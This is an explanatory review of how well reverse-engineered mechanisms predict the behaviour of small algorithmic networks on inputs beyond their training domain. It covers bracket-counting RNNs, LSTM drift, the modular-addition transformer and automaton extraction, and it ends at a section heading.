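# Predicting how algorithmic neural networks behave outside their training domain from their reverse-engineered mechanisms

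## Training domains, mechanisms and what counts as a prediction

Algorithmic neural networks are small networks trained on tasks with an exact rule, such as adding numbers, copying a string or checking whether brackets balance. The training data come from a bounded set of inputs, the training domain, for example all strings of at most 50 symbols. Anything outside that set (longer strings, deeper nesting, larger numbers) is out of domain. Researchers can sometimes reverse-engineer the network's mechanism, the steps by which its weights turn an input into an output, and describe it in a form a person can follow. Someone who knows the mechanism might be able to predict what the network will do with untried inputs.

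Bracket strings show why that would be useful. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones, using two types of bracket nested at most three deep. A set of balanced bracket strings is called a Dyck language. They trained on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. A network trained this way will return an answer for a string of 400 brackets, but the training data don't determine whether that answer is right. Correct performance on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. Simple recurrent networks mostly achieved it, averaging 95% on the test strings over ten training runs. Transformers mostly did not, averaging 70%, where guessing gives about 50%. The best simple recurrent network they found reached 100%,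 and the best transformer reached 82%.

Predicting a network's behavior inside its training domain doesn't strictly require a mechanism, because the domain is finite and its inputs can be checked one by one. This is easy for some tasks but impossible in practice for brackets, since four symbols make more than 10²⁴ strings of length 40. Even a complete check wouldn't establish what the network does outside the domain. As Butoi and colleagues note, infinitely many rules agree on any finite set of training strings and disagree on longer ones. Testing on longer strings extends the range checked, but there are always longer strings left untested. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested networks on inputs of up to 500 symbols, and they concede that they cannot strictly claim success at every length without extracting the procedures that the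 networks follow.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. It carries along a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds whatever the network retains of the symbols so far, and each new symbol updates it by the same formula. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied the simplest case, where the hidden state is a single number *h* that starts at zero:

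- after an opening bracket, new *h* = *U* × old *h* + *a*
- after a closing bracket, new *h* = *U* × old *h* + *b*

They proved that *h* ends at zero for exactly those strings with equally many opening and closing brackets, at every length, if and only if *U* = 1 and *b* = −*a*. In that case *h* is *a* times the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets.

Suppose training stops a little short of this, at *U* = 0.98, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, and the network outputs "surplus of opening brackets" whenever *h* ends above 1. This leaky counter classifies all 256 strings of eight brackets correctly, as does an exact counter with *U* = 1, so their answers on those strings can't distinguish them. On 26 opening brackets followed by 24 closing ones, the exact counter ends at 2. The leaky counter ends at about −6.6 and misses the surplus, because the contribution of the early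 opening brackets has faded. If the same 50 brackets are rearranged as 24 pairs of "()" followed by the two spare opening brackets, the leaky counter ends at about 1.7 and answers correctly. The weights and the threshold are enough to predict both of the leaky counter's answers before anyone runs it on 50 brackets.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the situation is realistic. The networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained nearly met the two conditions. In one version of the task, networks trained on eight brackets scored 100% at that length, 96.9% on average at 20 brackets and 92.7% at 50.

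A transformer handles all positions of its input together. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token, which is one symbol of the input as the network receives it. The network also needs a positional encoding, which indicates where each token is in the input. In many designs, this is a second vector added to the embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions. A head compares the current position with each earlier one and gives every pair a score. A function called softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the average of the information it gathers from those positions, using these weights. Further layers transform the result at each position, and a final matrix converts it into one score for each possible answer.

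### What reverse engineering produces

The best-known worked example is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 the way hours wrap around at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The transformer eventually got almost all of the test pairs right, and the researchers then worked out how it did so.

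The network treats numbers as angles. Its embedding turns a number *a* into the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for a few whole numbers *k*. The attention heads and the layer after them combine the two inputs by the schoolbook identity

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and its counterpart for the sine. In effect they add two rotations. For every candidate answer *c*, the output matrix then produces a score made up of terms cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Each term is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113. With a single frequency some wrong answers would score nearly as high, but the network uses five (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their waves peak together only at the correct answer.

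Part of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The matrix leading to the outputs is almost entirely made of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. The rest of the evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling or replacing a component to see what the network does without it. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the other parts were apparently doing slight harm.

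This is strong evidence about how the network computes its answers on the 12,769 pairs, but weaker evidence about anything else. An ablation tests a claim about what happens when someone tampers with the network, usually on familiar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that researchers often evaluate their interpretations this way and rarely by predicting outputs for unseen inputs. In their own bracket-classifying transformers, the effect of ablating a head on in-domain strings was only weakly correlated with the effect of ablating it on out-of-domain strings, so a head that has little effect inside the domain may matter outside it.

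### Three ways of leaving a domain

How much a mechanism can say about an out-of-domain input depends on how the input leaves the domain.

Sometimes the network has no representation for the input. The modular-addition network has embeddings only for the numbers 0 to 112 and the equals sign, so it cannot take 113 as an input, even though the rotation rule would give 113 the same angle as 0. Someone could add an embedding for 113 by hand, but the result would depend on the vector they chose. This is one of the most completely understood networks in the literature, but it offers almost nothing to predict outside its training domain, because researchers can check every input it has embeddings for and cannot feed it larger numbers.

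In other cases a representation exists but was never trained. Many transformers store a separate learned vector for each position. If training stopped at 50 symbols, the vector for position 51 may exist, but no training example used it. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) explain in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that such a vector receives zero gradient, meaning that training never adjusts it in response to an error. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces weights, and either way it carries no information about the task. They trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. Accuracy was perfect within that range and about 7% beyond it, with chance at 5%. Stretching the trained position vectors to cover the longer inputs did not help. Knowing the mechanism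 adds little here, because anyone who knows the training lengths and the type of positional encoding can foresee trouble without looking at the weights.

The remaining possibility is that every parameter involved was trained, and the longer input makes them act on a new range of values. In the leaky counter, for example, the same *U*, *a* and *b* apply at step 50 as at step 8, but the hidden state has a longer history. Here a mechanism can extrapolate in a non-trivial way, because the parameters it describes still perform the same function.

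Singh and colleagues give a transformer version. They trained the same copying network with rotary encoding, which rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so that the positional part of the score between two tokens depends only on the distance between them. "Look one step back" is then the same rule at length 48 as at length 12, and in their tests the head always preferred the right distance. Accuracy still slid from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48. The reason is softmax. Because the weights must add up to one, every extra token takes a small share from the token that matters. In an input of length *L* the right token receives a weight of

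1 / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average exponentiated score of the other tokens relative to the right one. If *r* is 0.01, the right token gets 87% of the weight at length 16 and 20% at length 400. So the analysis yields two statements about longer inputs: the rule for where to look survives, and the strength of the signal decays at a rate that someone can estimate from short inputs (assuming that *r* stays roughly constant, which in their networks it did).

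The distinction between untrained parameters and new ranges is not always clear. Some transformers compute their positional encodings from a fixed formula of sines and cosines, so no position is untrained in the strict sense. But the later layers may still receive combinations of values unlike any in training. Delétang and colleagues examined transformers trained on up to 40 symbols and found that the first-layer activations resembled those from training at length 50 but looked completely different at length 150. For recurrent networks, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes an "unexplored states hypothesis", which attributes failures on long inputs to hidden states that were never reached in training.

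However, a transformer may still work on a new range of inputs. According to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), it generalizes to a longer string when a shorter one in the training set can "simulate" its computation on the longer string. For example, a transformer that checks brackets by computing the share that are opening brackets gets one half for a balanced string of either 20 or 400 symbols.

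### Judging a prediction

Four questions help to decide how much a reported prediction is worth.

If researchers worked out a mechanism partly by watching the network process strings of 400 symbols, a claim about its behavior on strings of that length is closer to a description than a prediction. Analyzing the network only on in-domain inputs avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this, examining attention on the kinds of strings that the network had trained on. Their out-of-domain strings were no longer than the training strings, but had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, a combination that never occurred in training.

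The timing of a prediction also matters. An advance prediction is a statement about out-of-domain behavior that someone derives from the mechanism before observing that behavior. A retrospective explanation accounts for behavior that is already known. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "prediction" in machine learning, which means any output of a model, and in science, where it means a testable expectation whose failure would count against the theory. Retrospective explanations can be correct, but a network has so many parts that once a failure is known, it is usually possible to find a part that seems to explain it.

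The other two questions are whether the prediction was of success or failure, and whether it was right. They should be considered together because it is often easy to be right about failure. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. Even in the best of ten runs, simple recurrent networks passed 90% accuracy on only four tasks and transformers on only two. Someone who knew nothing about how transformers work inside could have predicted that they would fail on every task and been right about 13 of the 15.

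More recent results for transformers are slightly better. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. They tried three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random seeds for every task, and counted a task as solved if any of the resulting networks solved it. Six of the 16 tasks were solved, so predicting failure every time would have been right on ten. They compared seven theories of what transformers can do, six of which cover all 16 tasks. Of those six, only C-RASP beat that baseline, with 13 correct predictions. C-RASP belongs to a family of small programming languages modeled on transformer operations, and a well-known conjecture links short programs in such a language to length generalization. Star-free, a theory built on a restricted class of formal languages, tied the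 baseline at ten, and the other four scored eight each.

A correct prediction of failure also does not show that the reasoning behind it is right. Several of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested imply that transformers cannot compute parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The transformers did fail, but they did not fit even their training data, which suggests a difficulty in training rather than the limits those theories place on what a transformer can represent.

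A correct prediction is better evidence for a mechanism when it specifies where the network will fail and what the failure will look like. Predicting that the leaky counter will lose accuracy on longer strings is a weak test, because almost any network is likely to do so. A much riskier prediction is that it will miss the surplus when the opening brackets come in one long block at the start, but get the same brackets right when they alternate. A rival account would be unlikely to predict that pattern by luck. Butoi and colleagues found that their transformer struggled most with unbalanced strings that were only one or two edits away from a balanced one. Using a mechanism to identify those strings beforehand would have been far more informative than forecasting lower average accuracy.

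Which outcome is easy to predict also varies with the task. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports mean accuracies over 20 training runs for networks trained on up to 41 symbols and tested at 411. Accuracy was 100% on a task called First, 88.5% on Majority and, with one of two architectures, 55.1% on a lookup task called Index. A forecast of success on First would therefore be right even if it were made without studying the mechanism.

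## Counting in recurrent networks

The standard counting task for recurrent networks uses strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, such as aaabbb. A finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can't recognize these strings at every length, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of a's. In 1990s experiments, the network read such strings one after another and predicted each next symbol. The a's can stop at any point, so researchers ignored the predictions made before the first b. Every symbol after that is determined, so the network should predict b until it has read as many b's as a's, and then predict the a that opens the next string.

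Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks whose hidden state held two numbers on strings with *n* from 1 to 11, and tested them up to *n* = 30. Both numbers oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected at least one to work as a counter, rising or falling steadily with each a. After two million training symbols, four of the networks could handle *n* = 12 and one reached 18, but after another million none got past 11.

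### Distances that shrink and grow

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman published the standard analysis of these networks in 1999. The main ideas had already appeared in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego. Wiles, Blair and Bodén give a clear later account in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

The network updates its two hidden numbers with one formula when it reads a and another when it reads b, so a run of the same symbol applies the same formula repeatedly. A fixed point of a formula is a pair of hidden numbers that the formula leaves unchanged. It is attracting if nearby pairs move closer to it with every step, and repelling if they move away.

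An eigenvalue gives the speed of that movement. Near a fixed point, the formula multiplies the state's displacement along certain directions (the eigenvectors) by a constant, the eigenvalue. A value of 0.5 halves the distance to the fixed point at every step, and a value of 2 doubles it. A negative eigenvalue also moves the state to the opposite side of the fixed point at each step, which explains the oscillation Wiles and Elman saw.

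Each a moves the state closer to an attracting fixed point, so the distance to that point stores the number of a's. The first b moves the state near a second fixed point, which is repelling under the formula for b, so further b's drive the state away. The output weights divide the plane of hidden states with a straight line, and the prediction switches from b to a when the state crosses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eigenvalues are −0.5 for a and −2 for b, and the state starts at a distance of 0.4. Three a's shrink the distance to 0.05. Three b's then increase it to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the line lies 0.3 away, the state crosses it on the third b. Ten a's would shrink the distance to about 0.0004, and ten b's would restore it. Because the two rates are exact reciprocals, the state crosses the line on the *n*th b after *n* a's for every *n*, provided the arithmetic is precise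 enough to distinguish such small distances.

The trained network that Wiles and colleagues describe comes close to this. Its attracting point is at (0.44, 0.03) and its repelling point is at (0.05, 0.41). The eigenvalues are −0.775 and −1.36, and their product is 1.05.

Reciprocal rates are not quite enough, because the two fixed points are in different places. When the input switches from a to b, the state has to move from one to the other without losing the small distance that holds the count. The technical report addresses this with an alignment condition. The repelling point in its successful network is a saddle, which repels along one direction and attracts along another. If the attracting point for a lies on the line along which the saddle attracts, the b's first pull the state towards the saddle. A small displacement remains in the repelling direction, and it grows.

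### Four networks and how far they counted

The technical report compares four networks with this architecture:

| Network | Largest eigenvalue for a | Largest eigenvalue for b | Reciprocal of the value for a | Greatest *n* handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 | 8 |
| 2 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | −1.409 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.136 | 7 |
| 4 | −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.57 | 25 |

In networks 2 and 4, the eigenvalue for b is close to the reciprocal of the eigenvalue for a. Both networks counted well beyond *n* = 11, the largest *n* in the training set described in the report. In networks 1 and 3, the two eigenvalues are far from reciprocals, and both networks failed on strings with *n* below 11.

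Network 1 looks most like a counter. Each a lowers one hidden value and each b lowers the other, without oscillation. But the steps don't match in size, and after nine a's the network predicted the end of the string on the eighth b.

The table is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Networks 1 and 2 shared a training set and differed in their initial weights. The other two came from runs with different combinations of starting seed, training set and learning rate, and Janet Wiles had found network 4 in separate work. Network 1 had no repelling point, so its value of 0.832 is for the point where its state moved least. The table therefore contains only three proper pairs of eigenvalues.

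The report measured how far each network counted, then calculated the eigenvalues, and stated the two conditions (reciprocal rates and alignment) from the results. The conditions explain in retrospect why networks 2 and 4 did better, but nobody derived the limits of 16 and 25 in advance.

One test in the report comes closer to prediction. If each b undoes one a, the order shouldn't matter much, so the same network should also handle strings in which a's and b's are mixed like nested brackets. Network 2 had never seen such strings in training, but it correctly predicted the end of "aabaabbb". The report gives "aabaabaabbb" as a second success, though the string as printed has six a's and five b's, so it probably contains a misprint. The report presents these results as confirmation that the mechanism extends to other languages, but it gives only these two examples, with no success rate and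 no forecast made before the test.

### A rough estimate of the limit

None of these authors calculated from the eigenvalues where a network's count should fail. The following linear estimate is not in the technical report, and it is rough, but it shows how much the eigenvalues alone could have told them. Suppose every a multiplies the distance by |λₐ| and every b multiplies it by |λ_b|, where λₐ and λ_b are the two eigenvalues. Undoing *n* a's then takes about

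*n* × |ln |λₐ|| / ln |λ_b|

b's. For network 2 this comes to 0.915*n*. The count loses a little with every a, and the error amounts to a whole symbol near *n* = 12, at which point the network should predict the end one b too early. For network 4 the result is 1.051*n*, so the error runs the other way and reaches a whole symbol near *n* = 20. The real limits were 16 and 25.

The estimates are in the right order and not far off, but the agreement is partly luck. The eigenvalues describe the network only near its fixed points, and on short strings the state is still some way from them. The estimates also assume that an error of one symbol causes a mistake. Both eigenvalues are negative, so the state alternates between sides of the repelling point, and the dividing line appears to lie on only one side. The state could then cross the line only on every second b, which would give the network two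 symbols of slack. With that correction, the estimates become 24 and 39, which are too high.

The weakness is clearer in other networks. For network 3, the formula gives 5.6 b's per a, so the count should fail almost immediately, but the network reached *n* = 7. For the network with eigenvalues of −0.775 and −1.36, the predicted error reaches one symbol near *n* = 6, but Wiles and colleagues show the network handling eight a's and eight b's correctly.

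The eigenvalues help distinguish a good counter from a bad one, but they don't determine the *n* at which a good one fails. Finding that *n* requires applying the two full formulas step by step from the actual starting state, which for a network this small is the same as running it.

Wiles and colleagues explain why a limit on counting is likely. Storing a large count requires many oscillations before the state settles, which happens only when the eigenvalues are close to −1. At exactly −1, the fixed point changes from attracting to repelling. Good solutions are therefore close to a boundary where a small change in the weights completely alters the network's behavior, and ordinary training tends to find these solutions and then lose them. Noise or limited precision adds errors that become more likely as strings get longer.

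This account suggests that networks with better-tuned weights should count further, and they did. Wiles and Elman extended the range of their best network from *n* = 21 to *n* = 85 by making small changes to its recurrent weights by hand, although they don't report predicting how much a given change would help. Another group replaced ordinary training with a search that kept a random weight change only if it improved the network's predictions. According to Wiles and colleagues, one such network jumped from *n* = 42 to *n* = 49 without having been exposed to the longer strings.

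The mechanism also reappeared in networks trained on *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's. There the b's expand one distance to count off the a's while shrinking another to prepare for the c's. In one network with two hidden numbers, the eigenvalues were −0.725 and −1.42 for the first pair of symbols, and −0.762 and −1.34 for the second. The product of each pair of eigenvalues is within 3% of 1. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) reports that networks trained on further tasks also copied and stored counts. These results make it more likely that the analysis had identified a real mechanism and not a quirk of one network, though they don't show how far a new network will count.

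### Counters in LSTMs

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a later type of recurrent network, can count more directly. Besides its hidden state it carries a cell state, and it updates each number *c* in the cell state by

new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *g*

The gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and *g* lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current symbol and the previous hidden state. If both gates equal 1, and *g* is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, then *c* is an exact count with no upper limit.

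In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) contrasted this with the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a similar design. A GRU replaces each hidden number with a weighted average of its old value and a proposed new value between −1 and 1, so the result can never leave that range. They argued that a GRU might learn to count up to some bound seen in training but wouldn't generalize well beyond it, whereas an LSTM could.

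They then trained both kinds of network to accept strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's and reject all others, with *n* up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to *n* = 256, beyond which it rejected valid strings and accepted strings with one extra b. The GRU accepted strings with one extra b once *n* exceeded 38, well inside its training domain. In plots, the LSTM's cell state rose through the a's and fell through the b's, as expected from the argument.

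The GRU failed as predicted, but the test doesn't show why. The argument was about counts beyond the training range, and the network failed within it. Weiss and colleagues give a second reason that fits this failure better, which is that a GRU has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values to imitate counting, and this is hard to learn.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's error to drift. Its gates use a function that approaches 1 without reaching it, so the steps up and down are slightly unequal. In their example, a cell adds 0.99 for each *a* and subtracts 0.98 for each *b*. After *n* of each, the cell would stand at 0.01*n*, and at about *n* = 98 there would be room for one more *b*. The trained network must have been more accurate than that, since it worked up to *n* = 256, but its error was of this type. Weiss and colleagues offered this explanation only after seeing the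 failure. Someone could have predicted it by measuring the network's two step sizes on short strings and calculating when the extra *b* would appear.

A drifting count can also go unnoticed if the test is too easy. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. For the language of *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's, mean accuracy was 99.3% when the incorrect strings were random sequences, but 74.4% when they differed from correct strings by about one symbol. LSTMs with random recurrent weights, in which only the output layer was trained, scored 74.5% on this harder test, so training the recurrent weights did not improve accuracy on average.

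Dave and colleagues trace the problem to the way an LSTM reads out its count. The output layer receives the cell state only after tanh has compressed it into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh maps 1 and 2 to 0.76 and 0.96, which are easy to tell apart, but its values for 5 and 6 differ by less than 0.0001. If drift has moved the final count away from zero, the output layer may be unable to distinguish a correct string from a nearly correct one.

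### Where different networks fail

The direction of drift depends on the trained network. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained networks on balanced strings of up to 50 symbols with one type of bracket. Each network had a single recurrent cell, which was an LSTM, a GRU or a ReLU cell (which replaces any negative result with zero). On strings of 1,000 symbols, only one of the 30 selected networks got any string entirely right. It was a ReLU network, and it got 4% of the strings right. On average, the first error came at symbol 917 for LSTMs, 872 for ReLU cells and 473 for GRUs.

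They also reasoned about how each network would fail. An LSTM whose gate *f* stays below 1 loses part of its count at every step, and the loss is greater when the count is high. A ReLU cell that stays above zero is linear, so they expected the order of the brackets not to matter. A GRU can't keep its steps up and down consistent. They expected these differences to show up mainly where the count should return to zero. To test this, they built "zigzag" strings of 2,000 symbols, in which blocks of opening brackets alternate with equally long blocks of closing ones.

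With blocks of 500, the count should first return to zero at symbol 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before then because their count had reached zero too early. ReLU networks failed mostly at symbol 1,000, though some failed earlier, and GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. The LSTMs and GRUs also did better on zigzags with smaller blocks, as expected if they lose more of the count when it is higher.

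This is closer to an advance prediction than anything in the work on oscillating networks, but it is still loose. The expectations came from the type of cell, not from the weights of each trained network, and the paper infers the size and direction of each mismatch from the failures. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM had drifted the opposite way, needing one b too many, so knowing that a network is an LSTM with imperfect gates is not enough to predict which error it will make. The expectation for ReLU cells also needs a qualification, because a leaky counter's value depends on the order of its inputs and trained cells usually leak a little.

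### Exact conditions for a single ReLU cell

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) extends the conditions described above for a linear cell to a ReLU cell, whose value cannot go below zero. The ReLU cell counts correctly at every length if and only if it meets the same two conditions (a recurrent weight *U* of 1, and equal and opposite steps, *b* = −*a*) and *a* is greater than 0.

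"Correctly" here means that the cell ends at zero exactly when every opening bracket is matched by a later closing bracket. Surplus closing brackets are allowed because a closing bracket does not change a cell that is already at zero.

When El-Naggar and colleagues set the weights to satisfy the conditions, the network made no errors on any of their test sets. None of the networks they trained met the conditions exactly. Part of the reason is that meeting them exactly doesn't minimize the usual measures of error. In a grid of weights around the exact solution, error on short strings was lowest at a slightly different point. Even networks that started from the exact weights moved away from them during training. In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) responded by building a separate module that can hold only whole-number counts, which improved results. Lan and colleagues had earlier trained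 networks with a genetic algorithm instead, and proved two of them correct at every length.

As with the leaky counter, a small departure from *U* = 1 is almost invisible on short strings. Take *U* = 0.999, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. After *k* opening brackets the cell holds

(1 − 0.999ᵏ) / 0.001

For a count of 50 this gives 48.8, and for a count of 1,000 it gives 632. The cell keeps losing value as the brackets close, and it reaches zero on the 48th closing bracket after 50 opening ones and on the 490th after 1,000. In the balanced training strings, though, the highest count averaged only 8.5. After eight opening brackets and seven closing ones, the cell holds 0.94 instead of 1, which would still give the correct output with a threshold of 0.5.

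The height of the count should therefore matter more than the length of the string. To test this, El-Naggar and colleagues made a second version of each test set by turning about half of the opening brackets into closing ones. This kept the strings the same length but lowered the average highest count in the 1,000-symbol strings from 56 to 7. Before presenting their results, they predicted that networks would do better on these strings, because errors in *U* are multiplied by the count.

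One group of networks, trained from random weights on ordinary balanced strings of up to 50 symbols, got 0.4% of the ordinary 1,000-symbol strings and 99.0% of the modified strings right at every step. The cut-off at zero probably helped as well, since a surplus closing bracket when the count is at zero resets the cell and erases any small error it has accumulated.

This prediction about out-of-domain inputs was successful and covers both success and failure, but it is about averages. The proof contains a formula for the cell's value after any block of opening brackets followed by closing ones, so one could use *U*, *a*, *b* and the output threshold to calculate where an individual network first fails on a zigzag string. El-Naggar and colleagues plot the weights of their best networks beside the point where each one failed, but they don't report calculating those points in advance.

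### Leaving the range of states seen in training

A larger network may have no single number to follow. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* describes a network trained on problems that required counts up to 5 and tested on counts up to 9. At every step, the network output its running total and received it back as an input. It generalized to the larger counts, and the time it took grew linearly with the count.

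The researchers found two arrangements of internal activity that resembled a number line, one for quickly retrieving the starting value and another for slow step-by-step counting. Networks generalized best when their activity stayed within regions that were visited during training and where they behaved linearly. This plausibly explains both the success and the limit of generalization, and it agrees with the ReLU results, where problems arose at counts far above those in training. But the explanation was given after the results were known, and extrapolating from 5 to 9 is a short step compared with the LSTM's extrapolation from 100 to 256.

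Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, ran a stricter test on a related problem. They trained recurrent networks to carry out breadth-first search, which starts at one node of a graph and at each step marks all the neighbors of the nodes marked so far. Training graphs had at most 16 nodes and were at most eight steps deep. On much deeper graphs with many connections, 6 of 23 networks with the same design worked perfectly at first, then marked nodes before the search had reached them, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call a premature flood. All six had reproduced every step of the search on every training graph.

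The hidden state might have been counting steps and setting off the flood after a certain number, or it might have drifted towards the flood only while one input, each node's number of neighbors, was unusually large. That number is high in densely connected graphs.

To distinguish drift from counting, the researchers held that input at a typical value for the first *k* steps and then restored its true value. If the flood normally began at step *t*, under pure drift it should now begin at step *k* + *t*, because the early steps had no effect. Under pure counting, it should still begin at step *t* if *k* is less than *t*, and at step *k* + 1 otherwise. They scored each network from 0 (drift) to 1 (counting), having decided beforehand to classify scores of 0.25 or less as drift and 0.75 or more as counting.

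Three networks met the standard for drift, none met the standard for counting, and the other three fell in between. In one of the intermediate cases, the flood normally began at step 16. After 32 steps with the typical input, the flood should have begun at step 48 under drift or step 33 under counting, but it began at step 40. Steps with the typical input had apparently still moved the state towards the flood, but more slowly.

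These predictions were numerical, and the researchers had fixed the criteria for judging them in advance, which is rare in this literature. However, the predictions depended on already knowing when each network flooded. They covered how a change of input would shift a known failure, not which 6 of the 23 networks would fail. The result also did not carry over to two of the benchmark's own architectures, which don't receive the number of neighbors as an input. Some of those networks flooded from a fixed step on both sparse and dense graphs.

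## Networks that track a state

Counting requires unbounded memory, but many tasks only require a network to track which of a few states it is in. For example, to reject binary strings that contain three zeros in a row, a network only needs to track whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or has already contained three in a row. A finite-state automaton with four states can do this for strings of any length. If a trained network worked like that automaton, a four-state diagram would be enough to predict its answer to any string.

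### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a way of finding such a diagram. It relies on the observation that the hidden states of a trained network tend to form clusters, which may correspond to the states of an automaton. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each hidden number into *q* equal intervals. With *N* hidden numbers, this gives *q*ᴺ regions.
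2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol, and record which region the network moves to. Every newly reached region becomes a state of the automaton, and every move becomes a transition. A state is accepting if the network would accept a string that ended there.
3. Repeat this from each new region, taking the shortest strings first, until no new regions appear. If several hidden states fall in the same region, follow only the first to arrive.
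4. Minimize the automaton by merging states that give the same answers for every possible continuation.

The worked example is a network with two hidden units that has learned the three-zeros rule. With *q* = 3, there are nine regions. The search visits six of them, and minimizing the resulting automaton gives one that implements exactly this rule.

Different values of *q* can give different automata. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest automaton that classifies every training string correctly.

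In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tried the method on a language they didn't know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and labeled strings with it. Three of the four networks they trained on the first 1,000 strings learned all of them. Two of these networks yielded the same ten-state automaton, one of them at three values of *q*. The other extracted automata usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the recurring automaton was the hidden one, and a check confirmed it. The networks all made some errors on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on less than 1% of them, whereas the extracted automaton is correct at every length. The group's earlier paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), also reported extracted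 automata that outperformed their networks.

Omlin and Giles measured the gap on much longer strings. They trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden numbers, on the first 1,000 strings of a random ten-state language. These were short, since there are 1,023 binary strings of nine symbols or fewer. The average error rates were:

| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
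|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The extracted automata matched the task better than they matched the networks. Each string has only two possible labels, so an automaton and its network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the smallest automata therefore disagreed with their networks about 4.6% of the time, on nearly every string the networks got wrong. Someone who assumed that the networks had learned the task perfectly would have predicted their answers just as well.

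The larger automata had almost the same error rate as the networks on strings of 1,000 symbols. They might describe the networks better, but only if they make mistakes on the same strings as the networks, and Omlin and Giles don't report whether they do.

The third step of the procedure probably explains why the smallest automata did so well. The search follows the first hidden state to reach each region, and it tries short strings first, so this state has had little time to drift. The automaton treats every later visit to the region as a return to that same state. In effect, it rounds the hidden state after every symbol, which the network doesn't do.

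Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. That fits the rise in the error rate between 15 and 100 symbols, but the rate did not rise again between 100 and 1,000, possibly because random strings often contain a sequence of symbols that leads to the same state whatever came before. Such a sequence would let a network recover from an earlier mistake.

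Some networks did not drift. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported networks that correctly recognize strings of arbitrary length. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. An automaton for the task also predicts the behavior of such a network, at least over the lengths tested. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a given network will drift, and an automaton that ignores drift can't be used to find out.

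### Does the automaton depend on the observer?

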